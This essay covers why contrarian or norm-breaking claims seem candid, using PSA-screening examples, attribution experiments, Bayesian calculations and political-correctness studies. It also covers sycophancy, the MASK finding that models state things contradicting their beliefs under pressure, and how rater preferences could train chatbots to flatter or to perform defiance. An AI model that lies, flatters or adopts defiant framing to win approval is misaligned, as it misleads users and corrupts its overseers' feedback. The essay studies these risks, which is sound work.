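# Why contrarian claims feel more credible, and what that means for judging whether an AI is honest

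## What does it mean for a contrarian claim to feel credible?

A contrarian claim goes against something its audience can identify: the speaker's interest, a social norm, an official or expert consensus, a censor, or the listener's own view. People often take such a claim as a sign of candour. They reason that someone who says an awkward thing when a comfortable one was available probably means it. Much of the research on this inference concerns human speakers, especially politicians. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their answers, and those people may judge a chatbot the way they have learned to judge one another.

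### One question and two answers

Suppose a 60-year-old man in Britain, with no symptoms and no family history of cancer, asks a chatbot whether a PSA test is worth having. The test measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood whose level can rise with prostate cancer. The chatbot could answer in two ways. The official answer opens with the national advice against routine testing for men like him. The defiant answer opens with "doctors will not tell you this" and then says that PSA screening prevents deaths from prostate cancer. Both then give the same figures for benefits and harms.

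The evidence supports both. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, followed 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries. Some were repeatedly invited to take a PSA test, and the others were never invited. After a median of 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group, or one fewer death for every 456 men invited. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a review that pools three trials, estimates a smaller benefit of about one fewer death per 1,000 men.

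Screening also has harms. The screening group in the European trial had 30% more prostate cancer diagnoses, and some prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never have hurt the patient. Treating those cancers can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction, as Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) explains, and around 8 in 10 men with a raised PSA result do not have cancer. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026), the committee concluded that screening the whole population would probably do more harm than good. It recommended testing only for men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers. So the defiant answer states a real benefit, and the official answer reports how the committee weighed that benefit against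 the harms, but a man could learn the same facts from either.

### Accuracy, honesty, candour and perceived authenticity

The figures in the two replies are equally accurate. The accuracy of the phrase "doctors will not tell you this" is harder to judge. Under the government's guidance for family doctors, *Prostate specific antigen testing* (2009, last updated in December 2024), GPs were not to raise the test with men who had no symptoms, but any man who asked for it could have it. That guidance lapsed in 2026. Prostate Cancer UK's *Updates to the guidelines on prostate specific antigen (PSA) testing* describes the current position, in which a man who is worried can ask and the GP explains the pros and cons. So the phrase had some literal truth for years, but it also implies that doctors are hiding something, which is false.

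Leading people to that false conclusion can be dishonest. A speaker is honest if it says what it believes and does not try to create false beliefs. Someone who knows that doctors are hiding nothing, but opens with the phrase because it grips people, is dishonest even if everything they say is literally true. A chatbot that picked up a wrong figure in training and reports it in good faith is inaccurate but honest.

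*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy. A model lies when it states something that contradicts its belief and intends the receiver to accept it, and it is inaccurate when its belief is false. Across 27 models available by early 2025, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to know more, but they were, if anything, more likely to contradict what they knew when a prompt gave them a reason to.

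A candid speaker is honest and also volunteers relevant and unwelcome information. Ren and colleagues deliberately count only false statements in their test, not omissions, so a model could get a perfect score without ever mentioning a side effect. In the PSA case, a candid reply includes dull details such as the false positives and the risk of incontinence. Candour also depends on which number the speaker chooses. The 13% reduction and the absolute reduction of 0.22 percentage points describe the same trial result, and a speaker who quotes only the 13% has not lied. If the defiant answer ended after that figure, it would still sound like the franker of the two, even though it would tell the man less.

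Perceived authenticity is an observer's impression that a speaker is expressing its own views and not bending to outside pressure. *Vote for Me, I Am Authentic* (Luebke and Engelmann, 2026) reports that one line of research on political communication explicitly separates authenticity from honesty. In this research, politicians count as authentic when they appear unaffected by outside influences, consistent, and open about who they are. Politicians can stage all three qualities and have good reason to do so during campaigns.

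People can see a speaker as authentic without sharing the speaker's views. *Political Authenticity* (Kenny, Breitenstein and Lewis-Beck, 2025) describes an experiment in which British respondents read about an invented politician. They saw the politician as more authentic if he or she kept campaign promises consistently than if he or she sometimes dropped them under political pressure, whether or not they shared the politician's policy views. The respondents rewarded resistance to pressure, and a politician who resists may lose allies or office. A chatbot loses nothing by writing "doctors will not tell you this", and we cannot tell from studies of politicians whether people give it the same credit.

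If readers of the two PSA replies rated the defiant one as more honest or more accurate, part of that extra credit might be justified, because a statement that insincere speakers rarely make is some evidence of sincerity. Contrarian bias is the credit for honesty or accuracy that a judge gives a claim because it is contrarian, beyond what the evidence warrants. The bias would be easy to spot in this pair because the figures are identical and the phrase takes no effort to write.

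### Five things a claim can defy

"Contrarian" covers several conditions that often occur together but don't have to. One is that the speaker goes against their own interest. A urologist who earns money from biopsies does this by advising a man to skip a PSA test, though the man will notice only if he knows about the money. A private clinic that sells PSA tests and advertises them with "doctors will not tell you this" contradicts official advice but serves its own interest. A chatbot earns no money, so the nearest equivalent is the interest of the company that built it. A chatbot that advises a user to cancel their subscription to it would be going against that interest.

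A social norm is an unwritten rule about what people may say and how. Describing impotence in crude detail over dinner breaks a norm without contradicting any expert. Luebke and Engelmann list impoliteness and politically incorrect language among the signs that make an audience feel it is seeing a politician's true self.

A claim defies a consensus only if it contradicts what officials or most experts hold, and their views can differ depending on where the listener lives. The American Cancer Society's *Prostate Cancer Awareness Month* (2026) encourages men to talk with a doctor about whether screening is right for them. A chatbot that gave every man the same encouragement would be repeating mainstream advice in Ohio but going further than official advice in Leeds.

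Defying a censor differs from disputing a consensus, because a censor tries to stop people from hearing a claim and may do so even when every expert accepts it. Nobody censored the PSA findings. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the European trial, and the screening committee publishes its minutes. The defiant answer only hints at suppression. This is forbidden-knowledge framing, which presents information as something powerful people do not want the audience to know. It may be more persuasive because of reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened, for example by wanting or believing what someone has banned.

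Each of these four kinds of defiance can make a speaker seem candid, because each suggests that the speaker had a reason to keep quiet and spoke anyway. But when a speaker contradicts the listener's own view, the listener can easily explain the disagreement by assuming the speaker is wrong or biased. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased.

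In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that people trusted a model less when its instructions put accuracy ahead of agreement. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.73 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the version without special instructions. The accuracy-first version was more reliable in separate tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. It finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the other. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so participants may have trusted it less because it seemed cold.

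Disagreement usually lowers trust, but flattery can lower it too. The 2026 paper *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* cites experiments in which heavy agreement from a very friendly chatbot reduced trust, and attributes this to users finding the agreement inauthentic or manipulative.

A claim can both defy an authority and please the listener. When the committee's recommendation came out, Cancer Research UK's policy director, Ian Walker, said it would disappoint many people. A man who wanted the test and resents his GP's silence about it would find the defiant answer both welcome and rebellious. The same answer would contradict the official advice for a man who trusts his GP, but it would also contradict his own opinion. If the resentful man rates the answer as honest, we can't tell from his rating alone whether he is rewarding it for defying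 the committee or for agreeing with him.

An experiment on personal advice shows that an AI reply can easily agree with a user and contradict a consensus at the same time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Some participants read an AI reply that took the storyteller's side, and others read one that matched the forum's verdict. Participants rated the replies that took the storyteller's side about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more. Cheng and colleagues designed the study to test agreement, so it cannot show whether contradicting the forum also raised the ratings or trust.

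### How people's judgments reach the model

Such impressions matter beyond a single conversation because developers use them in training. Users sometimes leave feedback on a chatbot's answers. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters (people who score or compare answers for training or evaluation) also look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses a large set of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer and score new answers accordingly. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. No person needs to read the answers at this stage, so the training favors whatever pattern the reward model has found in the raters' choices.

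Researchers have worried most about sycophancy here, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth. Naveed and Fain point to earlier evidence that raters can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. If raters also prefer answers that defy official advice, their ratings could push a chatbot towards defiance in the same way. But a rater who finds "doctors will not tell you this" tacky and conspiratorial would push it towards the official answer.

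A careful rater can check an answer's accuracy. The figure of one death per 456 men, for example, is in a published paper and takes a few minutes to look up. To check honesty, the rater would have to compare the answer with what the model believes, but the rater sees only the answer. Developers have much the same problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that when developers cannot interpret a model's workings, they have no direct access to its beliefs, so the training objective cannot directly depend on them. The natural substitute is to reward true answers and hope that the model becomes honest as a result.

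The substitute can penalize honest answers and reward dishonest ones. By that paper's definition, an honest answer is the one that the model's beliefs make most probable. If a model wrongly believes that screening prevents one death per 300 men, its honest answer is 300, and a rater who checks the trial will mark it down. If another model believes the right figure but reports a wrong one because it has learned that raters prefer it, a rater who also believes the wrong figure will reward the model for misreporting its belief.

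Ren and colleagues partly address the problem by asking a model the same thing several times in neutral terms, treating a consistent reply as its belief, and comparing that with what it states under pressure. A rater choosing between two finished answers can't make this comparison, but can see the manner of each answer, including how independent it sounds. If that manner leads the rater to choose the defiant reply, the reward model's training data will include the choice but not the reason for it.

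## When is it reasonable to trust someone who says the unexpected?

Suppose a urologist who earns money from biopsies recommends a PSA test. He may believe the patient needs one, want the fee, or be doing what his colleagues do. If he advises the patient to skip the test, the fee can't explain the advice, so he is more likely to believe what he is saying. Social psychologists call this reasoning causal attribution: working out whether behaviour comes from the person or from the situation.

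Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, explains why unexpected claims can seem more credible using two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Under the discounting principle, a listener who sees a pressure that would produce the statement anyway gives less weight to other causes, such as the facts. Under the augmentation principle, a listener who sees the speaker go against a pressure gives those other causes more weight, because they must have been strong enough to overcome it. The listener may conclude only that the speaker is sincere, or may also conclude that the claim is true, which requires the further assumption that the speaker was in a position to know.

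### The astronaut and the submariner

The textbook chapter *6.2 Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution* describes a 1961 experiment in which Edward Jones, Keith Davis and Kenneth Gergen tested the idea with recorded job interviews. Each participant saw one of four versions. In two, the applicant wanted to serve on a submarine, in close quarters with many other people, and everyone involved knew that the job called for an extravert. In the other two, he wanted to be an astronaut, which in 1961 meant sitting alone in a capsule for days, so the job called for an introvert. For each job, the applicant described himself in one version as someone who liked company and in the other as someone who liked to work alone. Participants then estimated how he would answer a set of questions about himself if he were completely truthful.

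Participants expected 91% extraverted answers from the would-be astronaut who had called himself outgoing, and 45% from the would-be submariner who had called himself a loner. They expected 71% from both men who had described themselves as the job required, even though one had claimed to be an introvert and the other an extravert. Participants treated these convenient self-descriptions as uninformative, and changed their estimates only when a man had described himself as unsuited to the job.

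Later researchers disputed how general this result is. Messick and Reeder tried to extend it in 1972, but *Information Cues and Attributions based on role behavior* argues that they confounded how well a person's behaviour fitted a role with the person's occupation, and presents evidence that occupation alone could have produced their findings. In *Role Performance and Person Perception*, Colomy and Rhoades found experimentally that behaviour that fits a role can be about as informative as behaviour that breaks it. That is plausible for roles that few people can fill well. For example, we learn something about a surgeon when she stays calm, even though the job demands it.

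People also tend to overlook the situation a speaker is in. Jones (1979), in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, reviewed studies in which observers judged the attitudes behind someone's behaviour, and concluded that the tendency to overestimate the person's own part in it had held up well against methodological criticism. This error should lead listeners to give conventional speakers too much credit for sincerity, because they miss the speakers' reasons to conform. It should also lead them to give defiant speakers too much credit when the pressure is to disagree, for example when a podcast host's audience pays to hear experts contradicted.

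### Speaking against one's own interest

The best-known experiment on self-interest is by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Participants read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued for giving the courts more power or less. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor.

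The criminal in that experiment both surprised his readers and argued for something that would hurt him. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, point out that every earlier study in this line also combined surprise with sacrifice. To separate them, they had 66 students read the opening paragraph of an essay about who should get a university scholarship. The essay gave no arguments. Its writer, Bill Johnston, was Black, and his parents had not attended his university. In one pair of conditions, only one student could win, and Johnston recommended either himself or a rival, David Matthews. In the other pair, the scholarship would go to a whole group, and he recommended either minority students (his own group) or the children of alumni.

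Johnston surprised readers whenever he argued for the other side, but he gained trust only when doing so meant giving up a prize. On a scale from −3 to +3, readers rated his trustworthiness at 1.86 when he recommended his rival and 0.83 when he recommended himself. They rated it at 0.87 when he recommended the children of alumni and 1.36 when he recommended minority students, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up with 48 people, which also included a white writer whose parents were alumni, again found almost no difference between writers who backed their own group and those who backed the other.

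Petty and colleagues' explanation for this is that acting against one's group can look either principled or disloyal. Their participants' own explanations fit that account. Of those who read Johnston recommending his rival, 39% described him as selfless or something similar, while nobody in the group conditions mentioned selfishness or selflessness. The experiment was small, with about 16 students per condition, all white and at one university. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that surprise is enough. A doctor who attacks the medical profession may surprise us, but unless she visibly loses something by it, we have no good way to tell whether she is being principled or disloyal.

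Trust also affects how closely people read. When a speaker goes against self-interest, people tend to assume the message is valid and examine the arguments less. Joseph Priester and Richard Petty found this in 1995, mainly among people who do not enjoy thinking for its own sake. Petty and colleagues later predicted that surprise without added trust would make readers more careful. To test this, they gave 288 students an article proposing free tuition in return for work on campus. Some versions had strong arguments, such as freeing up money to recruit outstanding professors, while others had weak ones, such as freeing up money for paint and shrubbery.

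When the writer was promoting his own group, the quality of the arguments hardly mattered. Support for the programme averaged 5.04 out of 9 after strong arguments and 4.83 after weak ones. When he was promoting the other group, the averages were 5.94 and 4.65. So readers were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones when the writer's position was unexpected, and the change came mostly from students who were less inclined to think hard. The researchers did not measure surprise in this second experiment, so we can only infer that it caused the difference. They also did not directly compare personal interest with group interest.

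Checking a speaker's arguments protects readers better than trusting the speaker, even when the speaker is making a real sacrifice. People may accept weak arguments from someone who appears to be making a sacrifice when they would have rejected the same arguments in an ordinary sales pitch.

### An honest speaker can be biased

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) studied what listeners suspect when a speaker says what they expect. In the scenario, as Wood describes it, a company in a small western town was polluting the river. It could change its methods drastically and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked with either industrial or environmental interests. Others learned that his audience was either company workers or a group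 of environmentalists and businesspeople who lived off tourism.

When the speech matched the lawyer's background, participants thought he was sincere but doubted that he saw the issue clearly. When it matched what his audience wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. In both cases, he persuaded people less than when he went against what they expected. The researchers call the first suspicion knowledge bias, since his knowledge may be lopsided, and the second reporting bias, since he may not be willing to report what he knows.

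Wood cautions that few of the older studies measured what listeners expected the speaker to say, and that the predicted effects did not always appear. In a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one about whom they had no expectations.

*When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, by Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty (2020), separates the suspicion that a speaker is biased, meaning that their perspective is skewed, from the suspicion that they are dishonest. Researchers had often treated the two as one thing. The study found that people can see a speaker as both honest and biased, and that seeing a speaker as biased reduced credibility even after accounting for perceived dishonesty. For example, a urologist who has spent thirty years treating advanced cancer may be biased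 and sincerely overrate screening, while a copywriter who writes glowing advertisements for PSA tests they think are pointless is dishonest.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define a source's bias as the expected difference between its reports and the truth, and its expertise as how well its reports correlate with the results of later checks. If a friend always guesses journey times ten minutes too long, the friend is biased, but you can subtract ten minutes and get a good estimate. A liar is much harder to correct for, because the size and direction of the error depend on what the liar wants from you at the time.

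An unexpected statement removes only the suspicion of the particular bias it goes against. Suppose a lawyer with a long environmental career is running for office and tells company workers that their employer must clean up at once. He is risking their votes, so he probably means it. But his career would lead us to expect that view, so the workers have no new reason to think he has the costs right. Similarly, breaking a norm of polite speech or defying a censor shows at most that the speaker is willing to report a belief, which may still be one-sided.

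### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an unexpected statement should change a listener's mind. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Imagine two types of speaker, a candid one who says what they believe and a conformist who nearly always repeats the accepted conclusion. On some topic, candid speakers state an unpopular conclusion 20% of the time and conformists 2% of the time. The listener starts out thinking that either type is equally likely, and then hears the unpopular conclusion. Under Bayes' rule,

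P(candid | statement) = (0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.02) = 0.10 / 0.11 ≈ 0.91.

The probability that the speaker is candid rises from 50% to 91%. Candid speakers don't often say such things, but they do so ten times as often as conformists, and the inference depends on that ratio. So there is a sound basis for the intuition that someone who says an awkward thing probably means it.

A third type of speaker, the performer, states unpopular conclusions to get attention, whatever they believe, and does so 80% of the time. Suppose the listener starts with probabilities of 45% for candid, 45% for conformist and 10% for performer. Multiplying each by the chance of hearing the statement from that type gives 0.090 for the candid speaker, 0.009 for the conformist and 0.080 for the performer, or 0.179 in total. Dividing each figure by the total shows that the probability of a candid speaker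 rises only from 45% to 50%, while that of a performer rises from 10% to 45% and that of a conformist falls from 45% to 5%. The listener can be fairly sure that the speaker isn't timid, but can barely tell whether the speaker is candid or showing off.

The result depends heavily on how many performers there are. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and splits the remaining speakers evenly between candid and conformist.

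| Performers among speakers | Probability of candour before the statement | Probability of candour after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 66% |
| 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 32% |

The break-even point is about 13%. Above it, an unpopular statement is evidence against candour, because performers make such statements much more often than candid people do. The rule of thumb would badly mislead a listener who learned it in a village where nobody gained anything by being outrageous and then applied it on a social media platform that rewards attention.

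By the same numbers, a conventional statement should count only slightly against a speaker. Candid speakers reach the accepted conclusion 80% of the time and conformists 98% of the time. In the version with only these two types, hearing the accepted conclusion lowers the probability that the speaker is candid from 50% to 45%. Most of what honest people say is conventional, so a judge who treats every conventional answer as evasive penalizes speakers more than the evidence justifies.

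So far the calculation concerns only what type of person is speaking. To judge the claim itself, the listener also needs to know how much more often candid speakers state it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose that the unpopular conclusion has a 10% chance of being true, and that candid speakers state it 65% of the time when it is true and 15% of the time when it is false, which averages out to the 20% used above. Even if the listener were certain that the speaker was candid, the chance that the claim is true would rise only to 32.5%. With the three types and the 10% share of performers, it rises to about 21%, because what conformists and performers say doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If candid speakers were just as likely to believe the claim when it was false, as sincere amateurs with no access to the evidence might be, hearing it from them would leave the probability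 at 10%.

### When the claim itself is hard to believe

A statement can be surprising because of who makes it or because of what it says. The scholarship and pollution experiments mostly varied the speaker's interests, and participants in the pollution study started out neutral on the issue. A claim that is implausible in itself can make its source look worse.

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) discusses a simple model, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, of how a claim affects trust in its source. In the model, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random, as if tossing a coin. Suppose a listener thinks a source is as likely to be reliable as not, and gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. A reliable source would then assert the claim 10% of the time,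 and an unreliable one 50% of the time. If the source asserts it, the listener can reasonably lower the probability that the source is reliable from 50% to 17%, yet raise the probability that the claim is true from 10% to 25%, because the source might still be reliable.

People behave somewhat like this. In one experiment, 131 participants rated a person's reliability, read a plausible or implausible claim by that person, and then rated them again. For example, a man called Michael recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. On a scale from 0 to 10, plausible claims raised the rating by about 0.45 points and implausible ones lowered it by about 1.12. Collins and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 79 people on an online work platform. Plausible claims again raised ratings, by 0.51, but implausible ones lowered them by only 0.2, with likely values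 ranging from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. The loss of trust after an implausible claim is therefore less certain than the gain after a plausible one.

The companion experiments found that people can treat a distrusted source's endorsement as evidence against a claim. People found a claim more convincing after a reliable source such as a nurse endorsed it, but less convincing than before after an unreliable one such as a drug addict did, by 0.72 points in the original experiment and 1.73 in the replication. The Bovens and Hartmann model can't explain that drop, because it treats an unreliable source as a coin toss, which carries no information either way. A rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere can, since it allows for sources that are wrong more often than chance. It also suggests how a defiant claim could gain from official disapproval. Someone who treats health officials as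 reliably wrong would take their rejection of a claim as evidence for it, and might trust the defiant speaker more for having provoked that rejection.

Wood offers a related reason why going against expectations might stop making a speaker more credible. She argues that when a position is too far from listeners' own, they can't accept that the facts would lead anyone to it. She predicted that the speaker would then seem biased, whether or not listeners had expected that position. A listener who is sure that screening saves thousands of lives might therefore suspect that a urologist who calls it useless has a private grudge, however much money he loses by saying so.

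### Speakers who know how listeners judge them

The performer in the calculation above ignores the evidence for the sake of an audience, but real speakers can be subtler. *6.2 Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution* gives the example of a politician who defends a cause in front of people who oppose it. She looks more committed than if she had made the same speech to supporters, and may be more persuasive. A politician who knows this can choose a hostile crowd in order to win over the television audience. She may be sincere, but viewers who think she is giving up votes are mistaken.

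*Herding and Anti-herding* (2001), by Matthias Effinger and Mattias Polborn, models two experts who care about their reputations and give their opinions one after the other. If being the only smart expert in the market is valuable enough, the second always contradicts the first, regardless of their own information. A listener then learns nothing about the question from the disagreement, and taking it as a sign of independent thought would reward the expert for ignoring what they knew.

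Concern for reputation can also silence honest people. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Stephen Morris models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the person she advises, but that person worries that the adviser might be prejudiced. Suppose the adviser has good evidence that a programme to help minorities isn't working. If she says so, she may look racist, and nobody will listen to her next time. So she may recommend the programme despite her evidence, to keep her future advice credible. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information.

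Both effects weaken the simple inference. Suppose that fear of looking prejudiced cuts the rate at which candid speakers state the unpopular conclusion from 20% to 5%, and everything else in the three-type example stays the same. Hearing that conclusion now lowers the probability of candour from 45% to 20%, because most of the people still willing to say it are performers. This extends the example and is not a result from Morris's paper, in which the listener worries about prejudice. But it shows why a strong taboo does not make the people who break it more trustworthy. If the taboo deters candid people more than performers, it makes the unpopular statement worse evidence of candour as well as rarer.

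Having to give something up to state an unpopular conclusion can make the speaker more credible, provided that it deters performers more than honest people. Suppose that anyone who states the conclusion has to give up a scholarship, as Bill Johnston did when he recommended his rival. If performers then state it only 5% of the time and candid speakers still do so 20% of the time, the probability that the speaker is candid rises from 45% to 87%. The listener has to be able to see the loss and know that nothing else makes up for it. A scientist who loses a university post for a heretical book may earn more from the book than the post ever paid.

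Opening with "doctors will not tell you this" carries no such risk. A sincere person, a clinic and a crank can all write it just as easily, so a reader learns very little from it about which of them is writing. The models above describe people with careers and reputations to protect, and they apply to a chatbot only by analogy. But if a chatbot's training rewarded defiant phrasing, it would use such phrases often, whatever it believed. Its answers would then be the same kind of evidence as a performer's.

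## Do people who break norms of speech seem more authentic?

A politician who calls undocumented immigrants "illegals" breaks a norm of polite speech, and some voters will take this as a sign that she says what she thinks. On the attribution account, they reason that fear of giving offence can't explain her choice of word. *Tell It Like It Is* (Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino, 2020) tested whether people draw this conclusion. The researchers define political correctness as using language or behaviour to seem sensitive to others' feelings, especially those of people who seem socially disadvantaged. In six main experiments, they compared politically correct speakers with politically incorrect ones.

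### A senator's choice of words

In the first experiment, 415 American adults read part of a speech by an imaginary senator about immigration or transgender policy, then rated how easily other people influence the senator, for example whether he or she usually does what others say. The researchers used this rating as their main measure of authenticity, with a lower score meaning that the senator seemed more authentic. On a seven-point scale, the politically incorrect senator scored 3.66 and the politically correct one 4.06.

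The scale measures resistance to influence rather than honesty, so a liar who resists influence would score high on it. The researchers measured trustworthiness separately, partly by asking whether the senator seemed honest. On this measure, though, participants as a whole trusted the politically correct senator more. Conservatives trusted the politically incorrect one more (4.64 against 3.75), while liberals did the opposite. The politically incorrect senator also seemed less warm (3.74 against 4.33), mostly because of liberals' ratings.

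The two versions differed in opinion as well as wording. On immigration, the politically correct senator praised immigrants as hard workers who add diversity, while the politically incorrect one wanted to stop "foreigners from third world countries" from taking jobs from "real Americans". Each senator also ended by saying that the statement might be politically correct, or incorrect, but was true. So the politically incorrect senator both broke the norm and said so.

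A second experiment, with 305 people, came closer to isolating the effect of the label. The senator called for a national conversation about a group, using either an accepted term, such as "undocumented immigrants", or a less accepted one, such as "illegal immigrants". The gap in openness to influence was larger this time, at 4.46 with the accepted term and 3.77 with the less accepted one. But the speeches still differed in more than the label. The senator who used the accepted term paused to say what "the appropriate term" was, while the other said that everybody knew who the speech was about. Some participants may have been reacting to the first senator's concern with etiquette.

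The researchers then used videos of three real politicians. Jeb Bush, for example, talked about "anchor babies" in one clip and his pride in his family's diversity in another. Among 302 people, mostly liberal students, the gap in openness to influence was smaller (4.12 against 4.45) and could be due to chance. But participants felt surer that they could predict a politician's positions on other issues when the clip was politically incorrect, at 2.86 against 2.28 on a four-point scale.

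A follow-up with 430 people added a group who read only a politician's biography. On a scale where lower scores meant a politician seemed more independent, participants gave politically incorrect politicians 3.53, politically correct ones 4.02 and those known only from a biography 4.17. Breaking the norm made politicians seem more independent, but following it did not make them seem detectably less so. These judgments roughly fit the arithmetic in the previous section, because most speakers follow the norm and doing so reveals little about them.

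Most people don't seem to know that politically correct language makes them look less authentic. When the researchers asked 100 people how an observer would see them, only 22% expected this effect, and 38% expected such language to make them look more authentic. Few people are therefore likely to use a rude word in ordinary conversation just to seem sincere, but politicians might, because they have advisers to tell them what works.

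### When the insult lands on your own side

The early experiments mostly involved groups that liberals sympathise with more than conservatives do, so it was unclear whether conservatives valued blunt speech in general or only about those groups. In the fourth experiment, 801 people read a politician's statement about one of six groups. Liberals were more sympathetic to three of them (undocumented immigrants, LGBTQ people and supporters of abortion rights) and conservatives to the other three (poor rural whites, religious Christians and opponents of abortion). The politician referred to the group by either an accepted label or an insult such as "white trash".

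The table shows how open to influence the politician seemed. As before, lower scores mean greater perceived authenticity.

| Listeners | Group described | Accepted label | Insulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | One that liberals favour | 4.38 | 3.68 |
| Conservatives | One that liberals favour | 4.43 | 3.52 |
| Liberals | One that conservatives favour | 4.09 | 3.15 |
| Conservatives | One that conservatives favour | 3.89 | 3.73 |

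When the insult was aimed at a group conservatives favour, liberals rated the politician as much more authentic than one who used the accepted label, while conservatives saw almost no difference in authenticity. Conservatives also rated the politician who used the insult as much colder, at 2.96 for warmth compared with 4.17 for the other. This reversed the usual pattern, because liberals now noticed the politician's independence while conservatives noticed the unkindness.

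Rosenblum and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether listeners care about the group in question. The table supports this for conservatives. But liberals also thought a politician who insulted a group they favoured was harder to influence, so sympathy for the target doesn't always cancel the effect.

### Why rude speech seems less calculated

For the fifth experiment, the researchers asked 59 people to write down their true opinions on several topics, once in politically correct language and once in politically incorrect language. They picked 24 of these statements, covering liberal and conservative positions on immigration, abortion and transgender policy, and presented them to 358 new participants as the words of state senators. Each participant read both versions of one writer's opinion. The politically incorrect version again made the senator seem less open to influence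 (3.43, compared with 3.83 for the politically correct version).

Participants also rated each statement on nine qualities, such as how emotional, simple, scripted or strategic it seemed. They found the incorrect statements less strategic, and of the nine qualities, only this one statistically accounted for the difference in perceived authenticity. That fits the attribution account, but the evidence is correlational. Participants may have judged a statement less strategic because they had already decided that the senator was independent.

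Readers saw the politically incorrect statements as more authentic, but the people who wrote them had felt more authentic writing the politically correct versions. On average, the writers rated how authentic they felt at 5.54 out of 7 for the correct versions and 4.53 for the incorrect ones. Conservative and liberal writers both showed this pattern. They were writing on request, so the result may not apply to someone who chooses to swear at a rally.

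Most participants also did not want the senator who seemed more independent to act for them. When they had to choose which of the two should defend the shared position against the party's leadership, about 80% chose the politically correct one, even though resistance to pressure ought to be useful in that job.

In the last experiment, the researchers paired people who disagreed about federal funding for historically Black churches and had them debate live by text for 15 minutes. In each of the 486 pairs, the researchers secretly told one person to be either politically correct or politically incorrect. The other person then estimated how far they had changed their partner's mind. In the figures first published, these estimates averaged 2.91 out of 7 for politically correct partners and 2.40 for politically incorrect ones. The instructed partners themselves reported being persuaded about equally,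 at 2.52 and 2.36.

This suggests that polite debaters only seemed easier to persuade, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because the difference between the perceived gap and the actual gap was not statistically significant. The polite debaters' one advantage was that their partners reported changing their own minds slightly more, at 2.33 against 2.00.

Readers may wonder about these data because other researchers have alleged that several of Francesca Gino's papers contain falsified data, which she denies. On *Paper #20*, a Many Co-Authors page where Gino's collaborators account for their joint work, Juliana Schroeder states that Gino neither collected nor analysed data for any study in this paper. Schroeder and Michael Rosenblum audited the paper and found the raw data for every study. They also found that they had misprinted some averages in the fourth experiment and mismatched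 some debate partners' answers in the sixth. The journal published a correction in 2024, and the co-authors say that neither error changes the interpretation or statistical significance of the results. The audit was internal, but they have posted the data for others to check.

### A liar who seems authentic

A politically incorrect speaker might still be telling the truth, but Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, asked whether voters can see a politician as authentic when they know he is lying. They distinguish two kinds of lie. In a special-access lie, the speaker knows things his audience doesn't and relies on them to believe him, as Bill Clinton did when he denied his affair with Monica Lewinsky. A common-knowledge lie is about something anyone can check, such as the size of a crowd that has been photographed, so telling one openly flouts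 the norm of telling the truth.

The researchers argue that this can appeal to people who think the political establishment is illegitimate. Breaking the establishment's rules makes the liar unwelcome there, so his claim to oppose it becomes more believable. In the previous section's terms, he appears to be giving something up.

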